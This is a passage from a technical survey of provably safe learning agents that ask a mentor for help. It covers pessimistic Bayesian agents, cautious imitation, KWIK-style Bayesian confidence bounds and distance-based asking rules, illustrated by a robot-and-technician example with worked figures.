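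| The doorway is closed glass | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All rewards are zero from now on | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the top set contains only the first model, and the robot drives through. With $\beta = 0.95$, the top set also includes the glass-door model. Driving through is then worth 0.1 in the worst case and the detour is worth 0.6, so the robot plans a detour. With $\beta = 0.99$, the top set contains all three models, and both policies are worth zero in the worst case.

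### When the agent asks

The agent also keeps a posterior over *mentor-models*, policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it only on steps where the mentor acted. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with its posterior probability, and computes the value $X_t$ of that mentor-model in that world. It then draws a random positive number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2, and asks if

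$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad\text{or}\quad Y_t = 0 .$$

Suppose the robot is certain that the technician would drive through. With $\beta = 0.95$, $Y_t$ is 0.6. The robot draws the open doorway nine times in ten, which makes $X_t$ 0.9, and it then asks if $Z_t$ is below 0.3, which happens 15 per cent of the time. The overall probability of asking is therefore 13.5 per cent, and the robot takes the detour if it doesn't ask. With $\beta = 0.99$, the pessimistic value is zero and the robot always asks. With $\beta = 0.85$, it never asks, because $Y_t$ is already 0.9. If the doorway is in fact glass, the robot then makes a silent error to which it had assigned a probability of 8 per cent.

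Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight. They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking tends to zero. As long as some world-model and mentor-model keep their weight and together predict a higher value than the agent assigns to its own plan, the agent goes on asking with positive probability. The mentor's answers then either refute that prediction or show the agent how to do as well.

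Neither result limits the number of questions. An agent could satisfy both even if it asked at each of its first billion steps, or if it asked at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ and never stopped altogether. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds, but that general environments contain traps, which rule out the usual kind.

### Events without precedent

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An example of such an event $E$ is the robot's first ride in a lift. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. If a program can check quickly enough whether $E$ has happened, $\mu_E$ is also among the agent's world-models. Its prior weight is $c_E\,w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world and $c_E$ is the ratio of the two weights.

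Until $E$ happens, everything the robot observes has the same probability in both worlds, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. Misleading observations can lower the true world's weight, but by Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever falls to a tenth of its prior value is at most a tenth. The weight of $\mu_E$ is therefore likely to stay above $1-\beta$ until $E$ happens. While it does, $\mu_E$ must be in the top set, because all the models outside that set together weigh less than $1-\beta$.

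Any plan that starts by entering the lift then has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the pessimistic value is zero and the agent asks. The agent therefore never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

This proof does not use the random draw of a world and a mentor, which matters only for the performance results. Safety depends on the top set and the condition $Y_t = 0$.

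If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.9999, the bound is 0.9. With $\beta = 0.999$, the bound is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A single failure probability covers all events $E$ for which $\mu_E$ has at least this prior weight, because the proof depends on chance only through the posterior weight of the true world.

Such weights can be extremely small. A common choice of prior halves a world's weight for every extra bit in its program. A world that takes 100 bits to describe then has a weight of about $8\times10^{-31}$, and for a bound of 0.9, $1-\beta$ must be a tenth of that. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true world starts with a larger weight. This can raise $w(\mu)$ almost to 1, but it leaves $c_E$ unchanged. If describing the event takes 30 bits, $1-\beta$ must still be about $10^{-10}$. A top set this large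 can contain many far-fetched worlds, and the more it contains, the more often the agent has to ask for help or give up a useful plan.

A million uneventful trips along the corridor don't make the robot any more willing to take the lift, because they fit $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ equally well. The robot becomes more willing only if the technician drives it into the lift once. The theory assumes that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the next reward after that refutes $\mu_E$. The uncertainty signal therefore shrinks only with data that the mentor supplies. The robot is just as cautious about harmless novelties as about dangerous ones.

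The theorem doesn't stop the agent from bringing about a situation in which the mentor causes the event. Cohen and Hutter give an example where the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Let $E$ be the moment when an observer becomes 99 per cent certain that the coin is biased. $E$ would be unlikely ever to happen if the mentor made all the choices, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. If $E$ is simple enough for the safety theorem to apply, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that triggers $E$. It produces most of the surplus of heads, and then one of the mentor's coin flips triggers $E$.

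### Asking when the predicted value is low

The main recent successor to this agent, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), replaces the worst case with an ordinary average over all world-models. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes worlds with rewards as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best policy is $-1$ or lower. Suppose the only possibilities are a reward of 1 forever and a reward of $-L$ forever, with $L = 999$. The agent then asks for help once the probability of the bad outcome reaches 0.2 per cent, unless it has a policy that avoids the risk.

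This signal isn't enough for the agent to learn everything the mentors can teach it, so it also asks on a schedule that doesn't depend on whether it needs help. At step $t$, if no mentor is in control, it calls one with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lets that mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. This schedule lets Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps among the first $T$ at which the agent falls short of the best mentor by a given margin grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, for every $\epsilon > 0$. They also prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a simple unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. They call the earlier safety bound looser because it also depends on the complexity of the environment, through the factor $w(\mu)$.

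The share of steps with a mentor in control tends to zero, but slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million, and about a quarter of the time around step one billion. The performance guarantee takes even longer to become useful. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, each at most 1, and one term of the bound is $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. With $L = 999$, this term alone exceeds $T$ until about $2\times10^{20}$ steps.

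### An imitator that underestimates

An agent that doesn't try to outperform its mentor can manage without rewards and world-models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, give an agent only a class of mentor-models, which they call demonstrator policies. Again the posterior changes only when the mentor acts. A model belongs to the top set $\Pi^\alpha$ if its posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total weight of all models ranked as high or higher. The agent takes action $a$ on its own with the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to it, and asks with whatever probability is left over:

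$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a), \qquad \theta_t = 1 - \sum_a p(a).$$

Suppose that at some doorway one top model assigns probability 0.9 to driving through and 0.1 to stopping, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The robot takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it drives through with probability 0.6, stops with probability 0.1 and calls the technician with the remaining 0.3. If both models assigned probability 0.5 to each action, the two minima would add up to 1 and the robot wouldn't ask. It would know how likely the technician was to take each action, but not which one the technician would take next.

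If the mentor's true policy is in the top set, the robot never chooses an action by itself more often than the mentor would, so it never chooses one that the mentor would never take. The true policy stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is its prior weight. This guarantee is a form of soundness that uses the mentor's behaviour as the standard instead of a correct answer.

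The limit on questions is less direct. For a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right).$$

The left side adds up the cubes of the probabilities of asking. Bayesian prediction limits the sum of squared disagreements on steps where the learner sees an answer, but this agent sees one only with probability $\theta_t$, so the sum gains a third factor. A finite sum of cubes still allows infinitely many questions. If $\theta_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop. The frequency of questions must still fall, because if the right-hand side is $S$, the expected number of questions in the first $T$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

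Cohen and colleagues tested their agent in a small simulation, where it takes over from a travel agent recommending restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the travel agent says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1, which makes 531,441 possible policies. A client leaves if there is clear evidence that the recommendations don't follow the right probabilities. After 1,000 steps, the models in the top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client, so the agent used the lowest. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the travel agent an average of 487 times, or for about 4 per cent of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

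The theorem is far too weak to explain this result. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, as in the simulation, and equal prior weights, the probability that the true policy drops out of the top set is at most five in a billion. But $S$ is then about $2\times10^{50}$, and the limit on questions exceeds the number of steps in any run shorter than about that many steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which are very unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the agent. With the same figures and run length, that bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the mentor is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$.

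### Disagreement and novelty

The uncertainty signal in these agents is disagreement among hypotheses that still have enough posterior weight, so an agent may not ask in a new situation and may ask in a familiar one. If the imitating robot meets its first purple door and every model in its top set gives driving through a probability of 1, it doesn't ask. Now suppose its training pictures included thousands of half-open doors, but the technician has never shown it what to do at one. One top model gives driving through a probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.2. The lowest probabilities are then 0.2 for driving and 0.1 for stopping, which add up to 0.3, so the robot asks the other 70 per cent of the time. More pictures wouldn't change this, because only the technician's answers change the posterior.

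The pessimistic agent ignores disagreement that doesn't affect value. Two world-models may differ about the colour of the corridor behind the door, but if every policy has the same value in both, the difference never makes the agent ask. A disagreement about rare damage to the robot can matter even if the models agree on almost everything the robot will see.

With a rich enough class of world-models, though, the pessimistic agent does react to novelty as such. The event $E$ can be something the robot sees, such as a purple door. Every plan then has value zero in $\mu_E$, since no plan can undo what the robot has already seen. If $\mu_E$ is in the top set, the pessimistic value is zero and the robot asks. An observation is novel in this sense to the extent that the prior gives weight to a rule that singles out the present moment. Ebtekar and Cohen formalize this with *stopping complexity*,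 roughly the length of the shortest program that reads the history and halts at exactly that moment. "The first purple door" needs only a short program, but a photograph can be far from all earlier ones in feature space and still have no short description that sets it apart.

### Knowing when a Bayesian prediction is good

Bayesian prediction can also give KWIK-style guarantees, which bound the error of every answer and the number of questions. Suppose a learner averages the predictions of $K$ hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If one hypothesis is true and all start with equal weight, then by a classical result of Solomonoff, the expected total error over an infinite run is at most $\ln K$, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. This bound is about 6.9 for 1,024 hypotheses. The average is therefore nearly right most of the time, but the learner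 can't tell when, because computing the error requires knowing which hypothesis is true.

*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) shows how the learner can compute an upper bound on its error. The learner discards a hypothesis once the average assigns the observed data more than $1/\delta$ times the probability that the hypothesis assigns. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true hypothesis is never discarded. With equal prior weights, the signal $\hat h_t$ is the largest distance between the average and any remaining hypothesis, so the actual error can't exceed $\hat h_t$ while the true hypothesis remains.

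Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses remain about an automatic door, one giving it a 0.5 probability of opening and the other 0.9. Their average is 0.7. The theorem uses squared Hellinger distance, and the hypothesis farther from the average, 0.9, is 0.066 away. If the tolerance is 0.01, which keeps every stated probability within 0.1 of the truth, the learner replies "I don't know" because 0.066 exceeds the tolerance.

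The limit on questions comes from the sum of the signal over the run, which with high probability is at most $10K\ln(K/\delta)$. Each "I don't know" uses up more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so there can be at most

$$\frac{10K}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}$$

of them. For 1,024 hypotheses, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 10 million. The sum of the signal can reach about 100,000, although the expected sum of the errors is at most 6.9. Most of the questions that the bound allows are therefore needless asks, about predictions that were good but that the learner couldn't yet vouch for. Lattimore and colleagues note that the worst case arises when a different single hypothesis departs from the average at each step, and they expect better results in easier problems.

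Like the relaxed KWIK learners, this agent sees the true outcome after every step, even when it doesn't ask. It also needs to know the prior weight of the true hypothesis. With finitely many hypotheses, it can give them all equal weight. With infinitely many, it has to guess a weight low enough to be safe, and the number of questions grows at least in inverse proportion to that guess.

### Truth, computation and the mentor

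A hypothesis with zero prior weight never gains any, so all these proofs fail if the truth isn't in the class. Suppose every model in the imitator's top set drives through a glass doorway with a probability between 0.99 and 1. The robot then asks for help on at most one visit in a hundred and drives into the glass on nearly all the others. Cohen and colleagues concede that their assumption is often unrealistic, since no computational model matches a human demonstrator exactly. They think a good approximation in the class would plausibly also keep bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it. Even if the truth is in the class, someone has to set $\alpha$ or $\beta$ according to its prior weight, which nobody knows, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.

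If the class contains all computable worlds, the assumption that it includes the true one is much safer, but the computation becomes impossible. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent by going through every sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible values for each of the three, a discount factor of 0.99 and a precision of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps and there are more than $10^{414}$ sequences. They say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes and hope it will inspire approximations. The imitator doesn't have to plan, and its posterior is computable if the models are programs with a time limit. In the restaurant simulation, the posterior splits into twelve independent parts, so the agent doesn't have to update half a million weights one by one.

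The obvious approximation is to train several networks and query the mentor when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention an experiment by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer in which an imitator hands over control on this basis, and the experiment found this approach more robust. But the proofs depend on the true policy, or the true world $\mu_E$, being in the top set, and there is no guarantee that a handful of networks trained on the same data will include it.

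Finally, the mentor has to be safe, meaning that they avoid disaster while in control. This requirement is weaker than the one for a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in, because the supervisor must recognise a dangerous course of action in time. But as the coin example shows, the mentor has to be safe even in situations that the agent has brought about. A technician who drives a robot safely along corridors may fail to do so if it hands over control at the top of a staircase.

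AI safety research still uses the idea of considering many hypotheses at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that explains data instead of pursuing goals and keeps a posterior over competing theories to guard against overconfident predictions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) does not use a posterior, because it is hard to compute in complex environments. It assumes instead that an action the mentor called safe for one input is probably safe for a similar one.

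## Asking when the nearest past answer is too far away

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe an agent that asks for help when the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor gave a relevant answer. Of the signals with proofs, this distance most resembles the novelty scores used for neural networks.

### Chances that multiply

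At step $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows the action $\pi^m(x_t)$. The *payoff* $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ at input $x$ causes no catastrophe, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

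$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If a robot's payoff at each doorway is its 0.999 chance of getting through, it gets through 1,000 doorways in a row only 37 per cent of the time. Most learning theory requires the average shortfall per step to vanish as the number of steps $T$ grows, and this robot's average shortfall of 0.001 looks harmless by that standard. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total shortfall, not just the average, to vanish.

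The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Local generalization

Answers about one input can help with another only if the two are related. The assumption that relates them is *local generalization*. Inputs are vectors of $n$ numbers, and there is a constant $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every step $t$,

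$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The first term is the payoff at $x$ of doing what the mentor would do there. The second is the payoff at $x$ of copying what the mentor does at $x'$.

Suppose only the width of a doorway's gap matters, and $L$ is 0.1 per metre. The technician has driven through a gap of 90 cm, and the robot now faces one of 88 cm. If the robot drives through, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most 0.002 below the technician's. The assumption allows that the technician might have stopped at 88 cm, but only if driving through would have been almost as safe as stopping.

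The local generalization assumption can therefore fail when a small change in the input greatly changes the danger. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, discuss a spot on an X-ray that measures 3 mm or 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, an encoding that records only the size violates the assumption, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. A feature map that gives a glass door and an open doorway the same features violates the assumption for every $L$. The distance between them is zero, so the assumption would require driving into the glass to be exactly as safe as stopping.

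If each action's payoff changes gradually with the input and the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalization holds, with twice the constant that bounds how fast payoffs change. It can fail if the mentor sometimes picks a bad action, even when payoffs change gradually, because a good action copied from one input may do far better at a nearby input than the mentor's own choice there.

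### A proposal and a distance test

The agent has two parts. The first is a version of *Hedge*, a standard online learning algorithm that keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list. For each input, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and proposes that policy's action. To learn which policies are good, the agent asks the mentor at each step with probability $p = 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ and lowers the weight of the policies that disagree with the answer. The small parameter $\varepsilon$ also sets the threshold for the second part.

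The second part checks the proposal. Let $X$ be the set of inputs on which this check has already led to an ask, each with the mentor's answer, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy that Hedge has drawn. The agent asks if

$$\min_{(x,y)\in X:\; y=\pi_t(x_t)} \lVert x_t - x\rVert \;>\; \varepsilon^{1/n}$$

and otherwise takes the proposed action. The minimum covers only inputs where the mentor took that same action.

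Suppose the technician has driven through a gap of 90 cm and stopped at one of 70 cm, and the threshold is 10 cm. The robot comes to a gap of 78 cm. If Hedge selects stopping, the robot stops without asking, because the nearest "stop" is 8 cm away. If Hedge selects driving, the robot asks, because the nearest "drive" is 12 cm away. The gap is equally novel either way, so an ordinary novelty score would lead to the same decision in both cases.

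### How the two parts divide the work

A step is a mistake if Hedge's proposal differs from the mentor's action. The analysis of Hedge shows that the expected number of mistakes is at most about $T\varepsilon$, if we ignore logarithms and the complexity of the policy class.

The distance test limits how much payoff the agent can lose from each mistake. If the agent acts without asking, it takes the mentor's action from some earlier input $x'$ within $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ of the current one. By local generalization, its payoff is then at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$ below the mentor's. This soundness part of the proof holds with certainty at every input, and it does not require the mentor's policy to be on Hedge's list.

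Since a difference between two products of such payoffs is at most the sum of the stepwise shortfalls, the total regret is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon^{1/n} \times (\text{number of mistakes}).$$

Both factors have to be small. With two-dimensional inputs, a million steps, $L = 1$ and the theorem's value of $\varepsilon$, about $1.6\times10^{-5}$, the distance threshold is 0.004. If the robot used only the distance test, it could be slightly wrong at every step, and the bound would be about 4,000, which is useless because the regret can't exceed 1. With Hedge alone, it would make about 16 mistakes, any of which might be fatal. Using both gives a bound of about 0.06.

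The number of asks is harder to limit, because two inputs that triggered the distance test can lie within $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ of each other. We therefore can't limit it just by counting how many inputs fit into the space farther apart than that. The test uses only past answers that match the proposal, so if the technician stopped at 78 cm and Hedge later proposes driving through the same gap, the robot may ask about it again.

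Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore split these asks in two. If Hedge's proposal was wrong, the ask counts towards the mistakes, whose number is already limited. If the proposal was right, then all earlier inputs of this kind with the same mentor action must lie farther away than the threshold, or the robot wouldn't have asked. For each action these inputs are well separated, and the number that fit into a region of diameter $D$ grows as $D^n/\varepsilon$. Adding the random asks that Hedge needs gives roughly

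$$\sqrt{T/\varepsilon} \;+\; T\varepsilon \;+\; D^n/\varepsilon .$$

The signal shrinks as answers accumulate, because a single answer brings the distance below the threshold for every nearby input where Hedge proposes the same action.

### Mentors that nobody can learn to follow

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor may follow any policy, every agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps has worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

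Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has payoff 1 throughout. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges and lowest in the middle, where it has dropped as far as the slope $L$ allows. Because both actions have payoff 1 at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

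Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L = 1$, and the robot asks for help 100 times in a million steps. In at least 9,900 sections it never asks and can only guess, so it is wrong on about 495,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of failure of only 1/40,000, but these risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of getting through all the steps is about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

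The number of sections has to be between the number of asks and the number of steps. With a million sections, each error would reduce the chance of survival so little that even a robot that was always wrong would survive more than 60 per cent of the time. The theorem holds even if the inputs are uniformly random and the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

Restricting the mentor isn't enough either, because without local generalization a single mistake can bring the whole product to zero. Suppose the technician stops only for gaps within one narrow range and drives through all others. This policy is very simple, but a robot that rarely asks will probably never ask about a gap in that range, so regret again tends to 1.

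### When the guarantee holds

The positive theorem combines both restrictions. The agent has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and either of two conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the learner sees the right answer after every step. The inputs may then be arbitrary.
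- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are *smooth*. The adversary may choose only a distribution for each input, and no set of inputs may have more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a thousandth of the space can receive at most 10 per cent of the probability.

In both cases $d$ stands for the dimension of the policy class, as distinct from the dimension $n$ of the inputs. With two actions and $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$, the expected regret and the expected number of asks are

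$$O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right) \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\Big)\right),$$

where the factor $1/\sigma$ drops out under the first condition. As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of steps with an ask both tend to zero. With more actions, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

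Some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension are still learnable here, such as thresholds on a line, where the technician stops below an unknown minimum width. An adversary can force endless mistakes, as with the unknown weight limit, but local generalization limits the harm they do, because they occur ever closer to the point where the technician's action changes. A separate algorithm for one-dimensional inputs divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each, repeats the answer there, and halves any interval that receives too many inputs. With $L = 1$, widths between 0 and 1, and a single threshold, it can keep regret to at most 0.004 over a million steps with at most about 158,000 asks, whatever inputs the adversary picks.

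The general algorithm is much less practical. Hedge needs a finite list of policies that approximates the policy class, and under the first condition the theorem's upper bound on the size of that list is $(eT/d)^d$. For $d = 10$ and a million steps, that is about $10^{54}$ policies.

### The price of dimension

The exponents alone show how the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. For a million steps, leaving out constants, logarithms and the diameter term, they give:

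| Dimension $n$ | Asks | Distance threshold | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 670,000 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 950,000 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 512 | 993,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An agent that asked at every one of a million steps would have no regret. With 64 dimensions, the robot asks almost as often, and its guarantee rules out very little. In $n$ dimensions, the share of steps on which it asks falls to half only after $2^{4n+2}$ steps. That is 1,024 steps for two dimensions and about $5\times10^{77}$ for 64.

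The largest term in these figures comes from random asks, which the algorithm actually makes with probability $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ (0.25 for $n = 2$ and 0.95 for $n = 64$), so the figures are more than a loose upper bound. Dimension affects this probability through the distance threshold. Covering a high-dimensional space at a fine spacing takes more asks than there are steps, so the threshold has to be wide. A wide threshold lets each mistake do more harm, so the agent must make fewer mistakes, which requires training Hedge on more random asks.

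The proof uses $n$ only to count how many well-separated inputs fit into the space. If a network's features have 512 components but stay close to a two-dimensional surface, far fewer separated inputs fit, and the same argument should give a bound closer to the one for $n = 2$. One cannot tell which case applies from the number of components alone.

### Distance as a detector score

The agent's only difficult operation on its inputs is finding the nearest past answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that this operation "could be modeled as an out-of-distribution detector score", for which many methods exist. They add that the agent need not know $L$ or the encoding, as long as some encoding satisfies local generalization. But the agent still needs correct distances in that encoding, and the proof relies on more information about those distances than most detectors provide.

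First, the distance is measured to the nearest input that the mentor has answered. The robot's training pictures of half-open doors don't count, because the technician never showed it what to do at one. They would help if they came with the mentor's actions. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with such a dataset would considerably reduce the number of times the robot asks for help.

Second, the mentor's answer must match the action that the agent is about to take. A detector that pools all training data ignores which action the mentor chose. In the example with the 78 cm gap, it would report a distance of 8 cm and let the robot drive through, even though the mentor's answer at that distance was "stop". A separate score for each class, as in DUQ or the Mahalanobis distance, comes closer to meeting this requirement if the agent uses the score for the action it proposes. But those methods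 measure distance to a class mean or centre, and the mentor may never have answered a query near that point.

Third, local generalization must hold in the space where the agent measures distance. Training a network to classify its training images well doesn't ensure that it holds for new kinds of images, as the glass door example shows. A fitted density is also not a distance, so using a density in place of a distance needs a further argument.

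Small errors in the distances can make the covering term much larger. If a detector's estimates are always within a factor of two of the true distance, the loss from each mistake at most doubles. But the spacing of the inputs the agent asks about may halve, which multiplies the covering term by up to $2^n$, or about $10^{19}$ in 64 dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm relies on perfect distances, and they compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has yet built.

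### Environments with no way back

In the model so far, the mentor and the agent face the same inputs, and the only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extend it to *Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Some states may be unreachable from others, and nobody resets the agent.

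Without help, such an agent can face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with no way to tell which is which. With a mentor, it can ask before choosing. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then follow their own paths. A wrong choice here therefore adds to the regret at every later step. If the mentor takes the good branch and the agent takes the bad one, the regret is $T-1$.

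The new proof works with any suitable online learner, not just Hedge. It first limits the learner to occasional answers from the mentor, then adds the distance test. The last step extends the result to a decision process without changing the algorithm. Local generalization now means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same distribution over next states. The agent's guarantee applies to all admissible payoff functions at once, including those that represent the probability of moving into some set of states, so it limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's. A wrong turn can lose at most the rewards of the whole run, so the regret in the decision process is at most $T+1$ times the earlier total. That total had to vanish because a vanishing average would give a useless bound here.

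With a distance threshold of $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the bounds on regret and on asks both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

again leaving out the other factors. For a million steps this gives 100,000 asks at $n = 2$, against 250,000 before, and about 900,000 at $n = 64$. The improvement comes partly from a learner that makes better use of the fact that the mentor's policy is in the class, and so needs fewer random answers. The price is a slightly weaker limit on catastrophes, about 0.1 at $n = 2$ where the older algorithm had 0.06. For reward, a regret of 100,000 means that the agent may fall short of the mentor by a tenth of the maximum on average.

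Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Earlier work found the same exponent for infinite decision processes in which every error is recoverable, so the possibility of catastrophe doesn't explain why the bounds are weak in high dimensions.

### Convex regions, and no mentor at all

A stronger assumption about the shape of the classes can rule out mistakes altogether. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that answers customers' questions and can call an expert. A language model turns each question into a vector. The assumption is that questions with the same answer form a convex region, one that contains every point on the line between any two of its points. For each answer, the system keeps the convex hull of the questions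 that the expert has given that answer, which is the smallest convex region containing them. If a new question falls inside a hull, the system answers it; otherwise, it asks the expert.

Each hull lies within the true region, so the system never gives a wrong answer. It answers when a question falls inside a hull, regardless of the question's distance from earlier ones. It can answer a question far from every earlier one, much as the linear KWIK learner could predict the output for any input in the span of earlier inputs, but it may have to ask about a question close to an earlier one that lies just outside the hulls.

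For questions drawn independently from a fixed distribution with bounded density, the total penalty for asking grows only as $(\log T)^d$, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions. The result applies only when $T$ is at least exponential in $d$, and for $d = 64$, $e^d$ is about $6\times10^{27}$. Against an adversary, the penalty grows in proportion to $T$ even in one dimension. In this model a wrong answer near the boundary between two regions is penalized as much as any other, whereas under local generalization its penalty is small.

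For shorter runs, Réveillard and colleagues let the system ask until it has good estimates of the class centres, and then always choose the nearest one. The proof requires the classes to form well-separated clusters. They also tested a relaxed version of the hull rule on real question-answering data, using a threshold that allows more guesses and therefore more errors. The relaxed rule did better than the centre method and earlier baselines. Embeddings with more dimensions reduced the total cost in these tests, the opposite of what one would expect from the worst-case bounds.

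If an agent has no mentor but can safely do nothing, distance from a single reference point, which is closer to an ordinary novelty score, is enough for a guarantee. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give an agent a policy that works well at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows the policy, which can earn a reward of at most 1 but may cause a very large loss. The reward for following the policy changes with the input at no more than a fixed rate $L$, so the possible loss is small near the origin and grows with distance.

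If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, an agent that always tries the policy on the first input can have infinite expected regret. If every input is too far away, no agent can safely learn whether the policy works there or guarantee that its average regret tends to zero. Liaw and Plaut propose an agent that tries the policy only within a limited radius of the origin and stops wherever the evidence shows harm. For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero, although the bound again grows exponentially with dimension. Distance from the origin can serve as the signal because there is only one policy to try, so the agent needn't check which action an earlier answer supports. Without a mentor, the agent learns where the policy fails only by incurring some losses, but the radius limits their size.

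## Conformal abstention

Each of the earlier proofs depends on a link between the signal and the error. For example, a small $\lVert Qx\rVert$ limits how wrong a linear prediction can be, and a short distance to a matching answer limits the danger of copying it. *Conformal* methods work with any score, even one unrelated to the error. They set the threshold from held-out cases so that a chosen frequency holds on average, but they assume that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

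### A threshold from held-out cases

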